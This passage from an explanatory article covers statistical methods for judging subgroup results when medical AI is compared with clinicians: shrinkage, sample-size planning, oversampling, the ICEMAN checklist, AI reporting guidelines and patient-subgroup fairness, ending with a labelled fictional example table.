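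A generalist panel is the right comparator for some decisions. Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced clinics, where the alternative to the AI may well be a family doctor working alone. A cancer centre, however, would need to know how the AI compares with its own specialists working as a team with their usual tools.

Another study in *Science*, which WRVO (2026) covered, compared an OpenAI reasoning model with two experienced physicians on real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model outperformed them. The patients were closer to everyday practice than the journal cases, but the model was compared with only two physicians.

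## Combining information across subgroups

A hospital that wants to know how well an AI works in rheumatology can look at only a study's rheumatology cases or at all its cases. The rheumatology cases are few, so they give a noisy estimate, while an estimate from all the cases misses any real difference between specialties. In Adu Bonsu's comparison of two models that predict deaths in intensive care, only 57 of 156 patient subgroups were large enough to detect a meaningful difference between the models, and none of the subgroups defined by three traits were.

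Using the overall effect as the estimate for every subgroup can be more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately. It gave a smaller typical error in three of the four scenarios in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which simulated drug trials with 25 overlapping subgroups of patients. But in the scenario with the largest real differences between subgroups, the 95% interval for the overall effect contained one subgroup's true effect in only 2% of the simulated trials.

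Shrinkage, also called partial pooling, moves each subgroup's estimate part of the way toward the overall average, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Across these simulations and a second set, every version of shrinkage had a typical error 8% to 43% smaller than that of separate estimates.

### A specialty with a 30-point advantage

The usual starting point is the normal hierarchical model. It assumes that the true AI advantage varies between specialties along a normal curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The advantage that a study measures in one specialty, d, then differs from the true one by chance, with a standard error of s. The best estimate of the true advantage is

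μ + w × (d − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The variance of the measured advantages is τ² + s², where τ² comes from real differences between specialties and s² from chance. The weight w = τ²/(τ² + s²) is the share that comes from real differences, so on average only a fraction w of a specialty's distance from the mean is real.

Suppose the overall advantage is 10 points and τ is 5, so about 95% of specialties have a true advantage between 0 and 20 points. Two specialties each show an advantage of 30 points, one with about 16 cases a side and the other with about 150.

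| Cases per side | Measured advantage | Standard error | Weight w | Shrunken estimate | 95% interval, separate | 95% interval, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 15 | 0.10 | 12 | 1 to 59 | 3 to 21 |
| 150 | 30 | 5 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 to 40 | 13 to 27 |

A true advantage of 30 points would lie four standard deviations above the mean, so chance probably explains most of the smaller specialty's result. The larger specialty has more data, so its estimate keeps half of its distance from the average. The shrunken intervals are Bayesian, so they contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its values of μ and τ are right.

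Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* how shrinkage differs from a Bonferroni correction. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval. For the smaller specialty in a study of ten specialties, it would give 30 points with an interval from −12 to 72. Shrinkage moves the estimate, so it also reduces the exaggerated extremes that appear when a study has many subgroups.

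### Estimating the spread between specialties

In practice τ is unknown, so empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the same data. They take the variance of the measured advantages and subtract the average of s², which is the variance that chance would produce. Yu, Moehring and colleagues used this method to remove noise from the gains of their 140 radiologists.

With few subgroups, the estimate of τ is unreliable. Suppose five specialties show advantages of 30, 15, 10, 5 and −10 points, each with a standard error of 10. The variance of the five results is 212.5. Subtracting the 100 expected from chance leaves 112.5, so τ is about 10.6 and the best specialty's estimate shrinks from 30 to 21 points. If the best result had been 20 and the worst 0, a change of one standard error each, the variance would have been 62.5. That is less than the 100 expected from chance, so the estimate of τ would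 be zero and all five estimates would shrink to the mean of 10.

The estimate of τ is often zero even when real differences exist. With a true τ of 5 and standard errors of 10, this would happen in about 48% of studies with five specialties and 29% of studies with twenty. Estimates of the variation between clinicians can also be zero. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for urgent medical decisions, the estimated variation in accuracy between participants was zero, and the researchers dropped the participant term from that model. It is much more likely that the estimate was zero by chance than that the participants were all equally accurate.

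Empirical Bayes also treats its estimate of τ as exact, which tends to make the intervals too narrow. A full Bayesian model instead averages over all plausible values of τ. This requires a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the study. A common choice is the half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centered at zero. Its scale sets how large the differences between subgroups are assumed likely to be before the study.

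With only two to five subgroups, the data provide little information about τ, and the result can depend heavily on the prior. Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed GALLIUM, a trial of two antibody treatments in 1,202 patients with a slow-growing blood cancer. The newer treatment cut the rate of progression or death by about a third overall (hazard ratio 0.66). It appeared harmful in low-risk patients (hazard ratio 1.17, interval 0.63 to 2.19), but they had only 40 such events. Shrinkage with three different half-normal priors gave ratios of 0.89, 0.78 and 0.72, so the estimated benefit in this subgroup ranged from 11% to 28% depending on the prior.

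One suggestion is to set the scale of the prior on subgroup differences to the effect the trial was designed to detect. For an AI study planned around a 10-point advantage, two subgroups would typically differ by about 5 points under this prior, with a 90% probability that the difference is between 0.2 and 31 points.

The problem is as serious for small panels of clinicians. In *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies*, Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues (2026) analysed four junior radiologists who read 212 chest X-rays with and without software that removes the bones from the image. With a prior that expected a small improvement, the estimated gain in accuracy was 2.7 points, and the probability of any gain was 70%. With two vaguer priors, the gain was 0.5 points and the probability of any gain about 52%. Even the narrowest interval ran from −7.5 to 12.8 points. Four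 readers provided too little data to settle whether the software helped, so the estimate depended on the choice of prior.

### Shrinkage for right and wrong answers

The normal model fails for perfect scores. AMIE's 14 correct answers out of 14 in neuro-ophthalmology have a Wald standard error of zero, so w is 1 and the formula does not shrink them at all. The beta-binomial model avoids this by working with counts. If the AI got y of n cases right in a specialty and its overall accuracy is μ, the shrunken accuracy is

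(y + κμ)/(n + κ)

This is the accuracy the AI would have if the specialty had κ extra cases with average results. The less the specialties truly differ, the larger κ is.

AMIE's published scores in the ten eye subspecialties give estimates of about 11 points for τ and about 10 for κ. With these values, its estimated accuracy falls from 100% to 93% in neuro-ophthalmology and rises from 50% to 74% in ocular oncology, where it got two of four cases right. But a rough 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to nearly 30 points, and across that range the ocular oncology estimate falls from 83% to about 55%. Ten subspecialties with 100 cases in total are too few to show how much weight the four ocular oncology cases should get.

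Mixed-effects logistic regression applies the same idea to every answer at once. The model that predicts the log-odds of a right answer from AI use, clinician and case needs two more terms to cover specialty:

log-odds(right) = a + b × AI + gₘ + hₘ × AI + uⱼ + vₖ

The variable AI is 1 for the AI's answers and 0 for the clinicians'. The term gₘ describes how easy specialty m is for clinicians, and hₘ is the difference between the AI's effect in that specialty and its average effect b. The clinician and case terms, uⱼ and vₖ, are as before, and gₘ and hₘ are also random draws. The spread of the hₘ terms corresponds to τ, and the model pulls hₘ toward zero most strongly in the specialties with the fewest cases.

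Published medical AI studies often include only part of this. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which compared a later version of AMIE with primary care physicians, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) both give each case its own random term but have none for specialty. These models handle repeated answers to the same case but don't shrink specialty results. Each random term also needs enough data. For *Anonpsy* (2026), five psychiatrists judged versions of the same ten case histories, and the researchers used a Bayesian model because the ordinary kind can become unstable when nearly all the answers are the same.

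Researchers need to convert the output of a mixed logistic model before a hospital can use it. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) points out that the model's odds ratios describe a typical participant rather than the average over all participants. To get the AI advantage in percentage points, researchers can use the model to predict accuracy on every case in a specialty, once for the AI and once for clinicians, and subtract the clinicians' average from the AI's.

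### Borrowing from unlike hospitals

Shrinkage assumes that, before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect one subgroup, such as a particular specialty, to do better or worse than the others. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. *From mechanism to phenotype*, an article on trials that test one drug in several diseases, warns that researchers have to justify it explicitly. The article also warns that Bayesian models don't solve the problem of small samples, because they rely more on the prior when the data are weak.

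*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a case where the assumption is doubtful. The study used image collections from two American hospitals and one Spanish hospital to test how well a hospital could predict an AI's agreement with the hospital's own labels from 25 to 200 local judgments. It made separate predictions for six findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and for "present" and "absent" answers. Even 200 judgments come to only about 17 for each of these 12 combinations, so the methods could also use data from the other two hospitals.

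The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A single overall agreement rate scored 0.118, and empirical Bayes reduced this to 0.085. But a model that used only the local labels scored 0.086, so empirical Bayes gained almost nothing from the other hospitals' data. A mixed-effects logistic model that shared more information between hospitals scored 0.109. One hospital's images came from intensive care, where the findings were far more common than in the other two collections, so data from those collections were of little use for predicting its results.

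The empirical Bayes intervals were also too narrow. They were meant to cover 95% of later results but covered 87.0%, and only 78.2% at the intensive care hospital. These results measure agreement with each hospital's labels, not the AI advantage over clinicians, but the same thing could happen when a study shrinks a secondary hospital's result toward an average dominated by tertiary hospitals.

One remedy is to shrink each subgroup's estimate toward the result predicted from the subgroup's known traits. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combined subgroup results with predictions from a regression and found the combination consistently more precise than either alone. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of non-medical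 task from about 27 questions each. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them toward one common average barely helped. Using earlier models' results on the same questions, together with the grouping of the tasks into five benchmarks, cut the error to 5.9 points.

The equivalent in a clinical study would be to use independent ratings of case difficulty and to shrink the estimate for an imaging specialty toward the estimates for other imaging specialties. The same approach can handle small cells, such as senior cardiologists. *SureMap* (2024) builds the expected result for a cell from the effects of its separate traits, such as seniority and specialty, plus a term for their combination. The estimate for senior cardiologists could then draw on all seniors and all cardiologists, and differ from what those two groups suggest only as far as the data justify.

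### A failing specialty

A more worrying objection is that shrinkage can hide a real failure. Suppose the AI is truly 20 points worse than clinicians in one small specialty, and the study measures exactly that difference, with a standard error of 15. With an overall advantage of 10 points and τ of 5, the shrunken estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 7 points in the AI's favour. Its interval runs from −2 to 16, which excludes the true value of −20. This happens because, with τ at 5, a specialty 30 points below the average is six standard deviations away, which is practically impossible under the model.

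Wolbers and colleagues simulated a scenario in which the drug worked in every subgroup except one, which held 30% of the patients. Shrinkage made the drug look better in that subgroup than it was, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect there in only 73% to 93% of trials, depending on the prior, compared with 95% for separate estimates. Yet shrinkage identified the failing subgroup more often, ranking it worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for separate estimates, which more often ranked a small subgroup last by chance.

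So shrinkage is useful for deciding which specialty to investigate first, but less reliable for judging how badly the AI performs there. Some priors, such as the horseshoe, reduce the bias by pulling most differences close to zero while leaving a few large ones almost unchanged. Even so, the intervals for the failing subgroup were too narrow in these simulations, and a dozen cases seldom provide strong enough evidence to prevent heavy shrinkage. If a failure would be dangerous, more cases are needed to establish whether it is real.

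Some readers will also have good reason to want the raw counts. A shrunken estimate depends on which other specialties the study included, so it can change when researchers add or drop one. Anyone combining several studies also needs the original numbers, because shrinking results twice would pull them too far toward the average. Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing the shrunken estimates beside the ordinary ones. For AMIE and eye tumours, that would mean printing "2 of 4 correct" next to the estimate of 74%, with a note that the 74% comes mostly from the other 96 cases.

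## Planning and reporting subgroup results

Shrinkage can stabilize the estimate for a specialty with four cases, but it doesn't add patients. Researchers can do the most to make subgroup results reliable before the study starts, when they can still choose the subgroups, arrange for enough cases and clinicians in each, and publish the plan. After that, they can only report what they found, and readers have to judge how much to trust a claimed difference.

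### What to write down before the results

A pre-specified subgroup analysis is one that the researchers described in writing before anyone had seen the results. A good description leaves little to decide later. For a study of AI assistance, it might state that clinicians with less than five years of experience will gain more accuracy from the AI than those with five or more. It would also specify the test, an interaction term in a mixed model, and label all other subgroup results as exploratory.

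Each detail removes a choice that could make noise look like a finding. Naming the cut-point prevents the problem in the AMIE panel, where two reasonable definitions of "senior" gave different results from the same answers. Naming the test rules out comparing one group's p-value with another's. Naming the direction means the prediction can fail. If the AI helps both groups equally, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in the predicted direction in only 2.5% of studies.

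The plan can avoid a cut-point for seniority by entering years in practice into the statistical model as a number. If years in practice are normally distributed and the gain from AI changes linearly with them, splitting clinicians at the median loses about 36% of the information (1 − 2/π). Splitting 100 clinicians this way therefore gives about as much information as analysing 64 by years.

Planning matters most for subgroups that combine several traits, because they allow so many comparisons. Ten specialties, three grades and three hospital levels form 90 cells, which make 4,005 possible pairs. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen cuts this to 90 tests by comparing each cell only with its complementary group, whose members differ from it on every trait. The complement of senior cardiologists in tertiary hospitals would be less senior doctors from other specialties in lower-level hospitals,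 so a gap between the two could come from any of the three traits. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing comparisons after looking at the results, known as HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

Researchers can make a plan checkable by depositing it in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, which records the date. AI studies have a loophole that drug trials lack, because a language model can answer 300 vignettes in an afternoon, while a drug trial takes months or years to produce results. Researchers could run the model, notice that it is weak in rheumatology, and then, before collecting any answers from clinicians, register a comparison that predicts this weakness. A plan is therefore more convincing if it states whether anyone had already run the model on the cases, or if the researchers write new cases after registering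 it.

Subgroup results that weren't in the analysis plan can still appear in the paper, labelled "exploratory". An exploratory finding may be true and can justify a new study, but it can't be confirmed with the same data that prompted it. The label also needs to appear in the abstract and conclusion.

### How many cases and clinicians

The number of cases needed to measure accuracy in one subgroup comes from solving the Wald interval for n:

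n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Estimating an accuracy of 85% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 49 independent cases (3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.01). Estimating it to within 5 points requires 196. At 70% accuracy, the same margins require 81 and 323 cases. The largest subspecialty in the AMIE study had 17 cases.

Showing that the AI is more accurate than clinicians takes more cases than measuring the AI's accuracy alone. The table gives the number of cases needed in a study with ten specialties of equal size. In the last three rows, the true accuracy is 80% for the AI and 70% for the clinicians, and they answer separate sets of cases.

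| Goal in every specialty | Cases per specialty | Cases in the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy to within 10 points (at 85%) | 49 | 490 |
| AI accuracy to within 5 points (at 85%) | 196 | 1,960 |
| 80% power to detect the AI advantage | 290 per side | 2,900 per side |
| The same with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests | 490 per side | 4,900 per side |
| 80% chance of detecting the advantage in all ten, uncorrected | 580 per side | 5,800 per side |

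The last row is the largest because each test can miss a real effect. With 80% power in every specialty, the chance that all ten tests detect their effects is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Few studies can collect 2,900 cases, so most have to test fewer subgroups. Two or three broad groups, such as medical and surgical specialties, may have enough cases when ten narrow ones don't. Researchers can still report counts for the narrow groups without testing them.

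Rare specialties need oversampling, which means including more of their cases than a random sample would. If rheumatology makes up 2% of a hospital's patients, a random sample has to include about 2,450 patients to yield 49 from rheumatology. Taking 49 directly from the rheumatology clinic is much less work. Sutariya and Petersen did something similar for patient groups when they built a test set of 1,757 chest X-rays. For each of 11 labels, they drew 35 images from each of the five largest racial groups, or all the available images where there were fewer than 35.

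A study that oversamples small specialties gives a distorted overall result unless the researchers weight each specialty by its real share of patients. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are in general medicine, where an AI is 88% accurate, and 10% are in rheumatology, where it is 60% accurate. The AI's overall accuracy is 85.2%, but a study that sampled the two specialties equally and didn't weight the results would report 74%.

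| | Random sample of 400 | 200 from each specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology cases | about 40 | 200 |
| Standard error in rheumatology | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Raw overall accuracy | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Weighted overall accuracy | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Standard error of the weighted accuracy | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |

The balanced sample more than halves the uncertainty in rheumatology but makes the overall figure slightly less precise. A paper that reported the raw 74% as the AI's accuracy at this hospital would be wrong by 11 percentage points.

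If clinicians of one grade have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs seven of them to estimate the grade's average to within 10 points and 18 to estimate it to within 5. With the same standard deviation, detecting an 8-point gap between two grades with 80% power takes 26 clinicians per grade. The gap between paediatric specialists and residents in the study of childhood rashes was about that size.

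Researchers can include more clinicians without collecting more answers by asking each clinician for fewer. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, 300 answers give about as much information as 115 independent answers if they come from nine clinicians, and about as much as 250 if they come from sixty. Short sessions for many people therefore use clinicians' time better than long sessions for a few, provided that the researchers assign the cases at random so that no grade gets the easier ones.

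### Judging a claimed difference with ICEMAN

Readers can't change a finished study's sample size, but they need some way to rate the differences it reports. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) presents a checklist for this, called ICEMAN. Effect modification is another term for an interaction. The researchers collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, and 15 methodologists chose among them. A group of 17 trial researchers, review authors and journal editors then tried out drafts of the checklist on published claims.

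ICEMAN has one version for randomised trials, with five core questions, and one for meta-analyses, with eight. Each question has four answers, two that lower the credibility of the claim and two that raise it. The user then marks an overall credibility rating on a scale with four bands, which correspond roughly to the probability that the difference is real. The bands are very low (below 25%), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) and high (above 75%).

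The table applies the five questions for trials to the claim that AMIE helped fellows and consultants but not residents.

| ICEMAN question | The AMIE claim |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Their explanation came after the result |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | In most other studies, less experienced doctors gain more |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Sevgi and colleagues tested each grade separately; a rough interaction test gives p of about 0.05 for fellows against residents |
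| Did the researchers test few traits, or allow for the number? | They tested by grade and by subspecialty, on several outcomes |
| If the trait is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-points? | Does not apply, because grade is not continuous |

Every answer that applies counts against the claim, so its credibility would probably be rated very low. A small p-value alone wouldn't have made it credible, because ICEMAN gives the p-value no more weight than the other questions. The thresholds for the interaction test are also strict, at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. They divide p-values into four answers, and only the two below 0.01 raise credibility. Planning for 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes about 49% more cases, so a study that needs 1,160 cases per side to detect an interaction of 10 points would need about 1,730.

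Some experts in the group objected to fixed thresholds. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen values are arbitrary and that they don't know whether the ratings predict which claims turn out to be true. The best check would be to repeat the studies, but researchers very rarely try this for subgroup findings from trials.

ICEMAN's questions about direction, earlier evidence, interaction tests, number of traits and cut-points all apply unchanged to AI studies, but its assumptions about the data fit less well. In most drug trials, each patient contributes one independent result, so a correctly calculated interaction test has a sample size in the hundreds. When the subgroups consist of clinicians, a p-value of 0.001 can come from six people if the analyst treated all their answers as independent. None of the five questions covers the number of clinicians in each subgroup.

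In a trial, randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients comparable within every subgroup. A study comparing an AI with clinicians has this comparability only if both answer the same cases, or random samples of the same cases. Even then, the AI's advantage can differ between subgroups because of differences in case mix or in the accuracy of the reference standard, and an ICEMAN rating based only on the five questions could still be high.

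Earlier evidence can also become outdated, because a newer language model may fail on different cases from its predecessor, whereas a drug stays the same across trials. Findings about seniority may remain valid longer than findings about specialty, because they depend partly on the clinicians, who change more slowly than the software.

The checklist includes a warning about traits measured after randomisation, which is also useful for AI studies. For instance, clinicians who trusted the AI more may seem to gain more from it, but if researchers measured trust after the clinicians had seen the AI's answers, a good experience with the AI could have produced the trust.

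The first question in the version for meta-analyses is whether the subgroups come from the same studies or from different ones. Another is whether comparisons between studies include a large number of studies. Most of the specialty differences in the meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues would do badly on both questions.

ICEMAN covers only claims that an effect differs between subgroups, and Schandelmaier and colleagues write that claims of no difference would need other criteria. Such claims are common in AI studies, for example when researchers report that an AI "eliminated" the gap between generalists and specialists, or that it works equally well for all patients.

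### What the reporting guidelines cover

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper has to contain, and many medical journals expect researchers to follow the one that fits their type of study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, the established checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, to AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome, and *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI for language models.

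STARD-AI has 40 items, of which 14 are new, including one on errors, algorithmic bias and fairness. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written papers, paraphrases all 40 and marks those unchanged from the 2015 version of STARD. The unchanged item most useful for subgroups requires "Any analyses of variability in diagnostic accuracy, distinguishing prespecified from exploratory", as worded in EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*. Other unchanged items require the intended sample size "and how it was determined", and estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals.

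TRIPOD+AI has the clearest wording on subgroups. Item 23a in the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) is "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". Its examples are sociodemographic, such as sex and ethnicity. Items 12d and 23b cover differences in performance between hospitals or countries. Under item 10, researchers justify that the study was large enough "to answer the research question". If the question is about subgroups, that should mean each subgroup was large enough.

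TRIPOD-LLM, the guideline that fits most of the studies of language models described so far, is the least specific of the guidelines. None of its 19 main items and 50 subitems is about subgroup results, confidence intervals or the justification of sample size. Item 17 covers performance "according to pre-specified metrics", so researchers have to choose the metrics in advance, but not the subgroups. Item 19b includes statistical uncertainty among the limitations to discuss. The items on protocols and registration apply only when researchers evaluate a model in a healthcare setting, so they don't cover a study that compares a chatbot with doctors on written vignettes.

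| Topic | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup results | Analyses of variability in accuracy | "Any key subgroups" | No item |
| Pre-specified or exploratory | Yes, for analyses of variability | No item | Metrics only |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes, also for subgroups | No item |
| Justification of sample size | Yes | Yes | No item |
| Protocol and registration | Yes | Yes | Only in healthcare settings |
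| Multiple comparisons | No item | No item | No item |
| Subgroups of clinicians | Not named | Not named | Not named |

These guidelines mostly treat clinicians as assessors of the AI's output. Item 7d of TRIPOD-LLM covers the assessors' qualifications and how far they agreed. Item 7e covers how researchers compared the model with "other LLMs, humans, and other benchmarks", but not how many humans there were or how they were grouped. A paper could satisfy both items and still report that an AI matched "senior physicians" without disclosing that there were three of them. STARD-AI's item on variability is broad enough to include a split by clinician grade, but does not specify one.

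CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, has similar items on evaluation. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a copy that one research team filled in for its own study, includes items on "how the sample size was determined" and on the number and characteristics of the team members who evaluated the chatbot. These team members are also graders, not a comparison panel.

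*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended the CONSORT 2010 statement to randomised trials of AI. Under CONSORT 2010, researchers should already separate pre-specified subgroup analyses from exploratory ones. A trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to an AI therefore falls under a stricter rule for subgroup analyses than a study that compares the same AI with the same clinicians on vignettes.

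Researchers don't always follow reporting guidelines. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* reviewed nine studies that used language models to extract data from pathology reports and checked them against TRIPOD+AI. All nine fully reported who was eligible, but only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not mention fairness. Two had registered protocols. Few of the 23 studies in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* addressed fairness or bias.

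Compliance is better on general items. In *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis, treatment*, every study described its data sources and discussed its limitations. The gaps in the other two reviews concern topics added to the checklists more recently, and they may narrow as researchers get used to these topics. But even a fully compliant paper could omit the number of clinicians per grade and the number of comparisons, because the guidelines for these studies have no item on either.

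### Patient subgroups and hidden harm

Advice to test fewer subgroups seems to conflict with the demand that researchers examine how an AI performs for patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. There are strong reasons for that demand. An average can hide poor performance in one group, and researchers who don't check may not discover the problem until the system has harmed patients.

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die in hospital. They measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which combines the share of deaths the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The area was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The researchers want medical AI to come with something like a package insert that lists performance by subgroup. They note that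 the EU's AI Act already requires the instructions for high-risk systems to include performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate.

These subgroup scores need careful interpretation. The model scored highest for Hispanic patients, at 0.77, but they made up only 3% of the data, and the difference from white patients was not significant. The differences between men and women and between white and Asian patients were not significant either, but the model performed significantly better for white than for Black patients.

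Part of the gap between Black patients and the average may come from using a precision-recall measure. Sutariya and Petersen warn that researchers can't meaningfully compare precision-recall results between groups with different rates of the outcome. In this dataset, 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% overall. If a model flagged 80% of the patients who died and 10% of the survivors in every group, 54% of its warnings would be correct in a group where 13% die, but only 44% in a group where 9% die. On the ordinary area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the death rate, the evaluated model scored 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall.

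A measure can also hide a real problem. In the chest X-ray study by Sutariya and Petersen, the area under the curve did not differ significantly between racial groups. But at the threshold the researchers chose, the rate at which the model wrongly labelled patients with disease as healthy did differ significantly. Patients receive care according to the threshold, so one group could have more missed diagnoses even if the areas under the curve were equal.

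*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a dataset is missing patients from some subgroups. The paper evaluates SAMIL, a model that detects aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, in ultrasound scans. The dataset had 599 labelled scans from one Boston hospital, split into training and test data in three different ways. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy across three groups: patients with no, early and significant stenosis.

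| Patients | Scans in the dataset | Scans per test set | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 100–106 | 73.6% | 62.7–83.8% |
| Black | 27 | 4–5 | 62.7% | 0–100% |
| Asian | 43 | 6–7 | 59.7% | 33.3–100% |
| Latino | 17 | 3–8 | 88.7% | 33.3–100% |

The interval is 21.1 points wide for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points wide for the other groups. For Black patients it covers every possible value, so the data don't rule out any level of performance. A second model, PanEcho, perfectly separated Latino patients with and without stenosis in two test sets. In the third, which had three scans of Latino patients, it ranked every scan without stenosis above every scan with it.

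Even the comparison of 338 scans from men with 254 from women was unstable. SAMIL was 29 points more accurate for women in one test set and 4 points more accurate for men in another. Feeney and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They conclude that there is too little evidence that the models are suitable for these subgroups, and they don't claim that the models work equally well across them.

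A wide confidence interval does not show that an AI performs equally well in two groups. To show that an AI is at most 10 percentage points less accurate for one group of patients than for another, researchers need an interval for the difference that lies entirely above −10 points. If the true accuracy is 85% in both groups, a study needs about 200 patients from each to have an 80% chance of showing this. Feeney and colleagues examined a large American set of heart scans in which 0.09% of the patients were American Indian. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 200,000 patients to include 200 American Indian patients. Feeney and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting under-represented groups directly.

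Researchers can check small patient groups for failures and still be cautious about subgroup claims, because the possible mistakes have different consequences. Wrongly suspecting that an AI fails a group of patients usually leads to another round of data collection, while wrongly assuming that it works can harm patients. That justifies looking at every patient group, however small, and treating a bad result as a reason to collect more data. A claim that an AI beats junior doctors, or should replace specialists in neurology, needs much stronger evidence before anyone acts on it, because it leads directly to a decision about staffing or use.

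A minimum group size, like the one users can set in Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, prevents misleading percentages but also hides the smallest groups. Printing the counts keeps those groups in the paper, so their results can be pooled across studies. Ten hospitals that each published results for 27 Black patients would together provide 270, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

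TRIPOD-LLM is weaker than TRIPOD+AI on subgroup reporting. Feeney and colleagues note that it dropped the description of known health inequalities and the reporting of patient numbers for key demographic groups.

### A model table

The table below shows how a fictional study could report its subgroups. An AI answered all 600 cases, and each case also went at random to one of 60 clinicians. Every clinician answered four cases in cardiology, four in neurology and two in rheumatology, which the researchers oversampled. Before anyone ran the AI on the cases, the researchers registered two interaction tests. One would test their prediction that the AI advantage would be larger against juniors than against seniors. The other would test for any difference in the AI advantage between specialties, with no predicted direction.

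| Subgroup | Cases | Clinicians | AI correct | Clinicians correct | Only AI right | Only clinician right | AI advantage, points (95% interval) | Interaction test | Pre-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 60 | 489 | 429 | 127 | 67 | 10.0 (4.5 to 15.5) | | Yes |
| Juniors | 300 | 30 | 246 | 201 | 75 | 30 | 15.0 (6.9 to 23.1) | p = 0.07 | Yes |
| Seniors | 300 | 30 | 243 | 228 | 52 | 37 | 5.0 (−2.7 to 12.7) | | Yes |
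| Cardiology | 240 | 60 | 200 | 176 | 50 | 26 | 10.0 (2.3 to 17.7) | p = 0.75 | Yes |
| Neurology | 240 | 60 | 199 | 171 | 54 | 26 | 11.7 (3.8 to 19.5) | | Yes |
| Rheumatology | 120 | 60 | 90 | 82 | 23 | 15 | 6.7 (−3.8 to 17.1) | | Yes |
| Tertiary hospitals | 540 | 54 | 439 | 394 | 107 | 62 | 8.3 (2.6 to 14.1) | p = 0.14 | No, exploratory |
| Secondary hospitals | 60 | 6 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 25.0 (1.2 to 48.8) | | No, exploratory |

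Each p-value applies to the whole set of subgroups that starts in its row. The intervals use the paired formula with a t multiplier that depends on the number of clinicians. They are widened for an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same clinician, which a real study would estimate from its data. Readers can redo the calculation with a different correlation because the table includes the cases that only one side got right.

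The AI's advantage is significant against juniors but not against seniors, and without the interaction test column, readers could take this as proof that the advantage depends on seniority. The difference between the two advantages is 10 points, with an interval from −1 to 21. Under ICEMAN, the researchers' correct prediction of the direction counts in favour of a real difference, but the p-value of 0.07 counts against it. The AI's accuracy was 82% on the juniors' cases and 81% on the seniors', which suggests that the two grades had cases of similar difficulty.

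The overall advantage of 10.0 points applies to a sample in which one case in five is from rheumatology. At a hospital where 50% of patients are in cardiology, 45% in neurology and 5% in rheumatology, the same results give a weighted advantage of 10.6 points.

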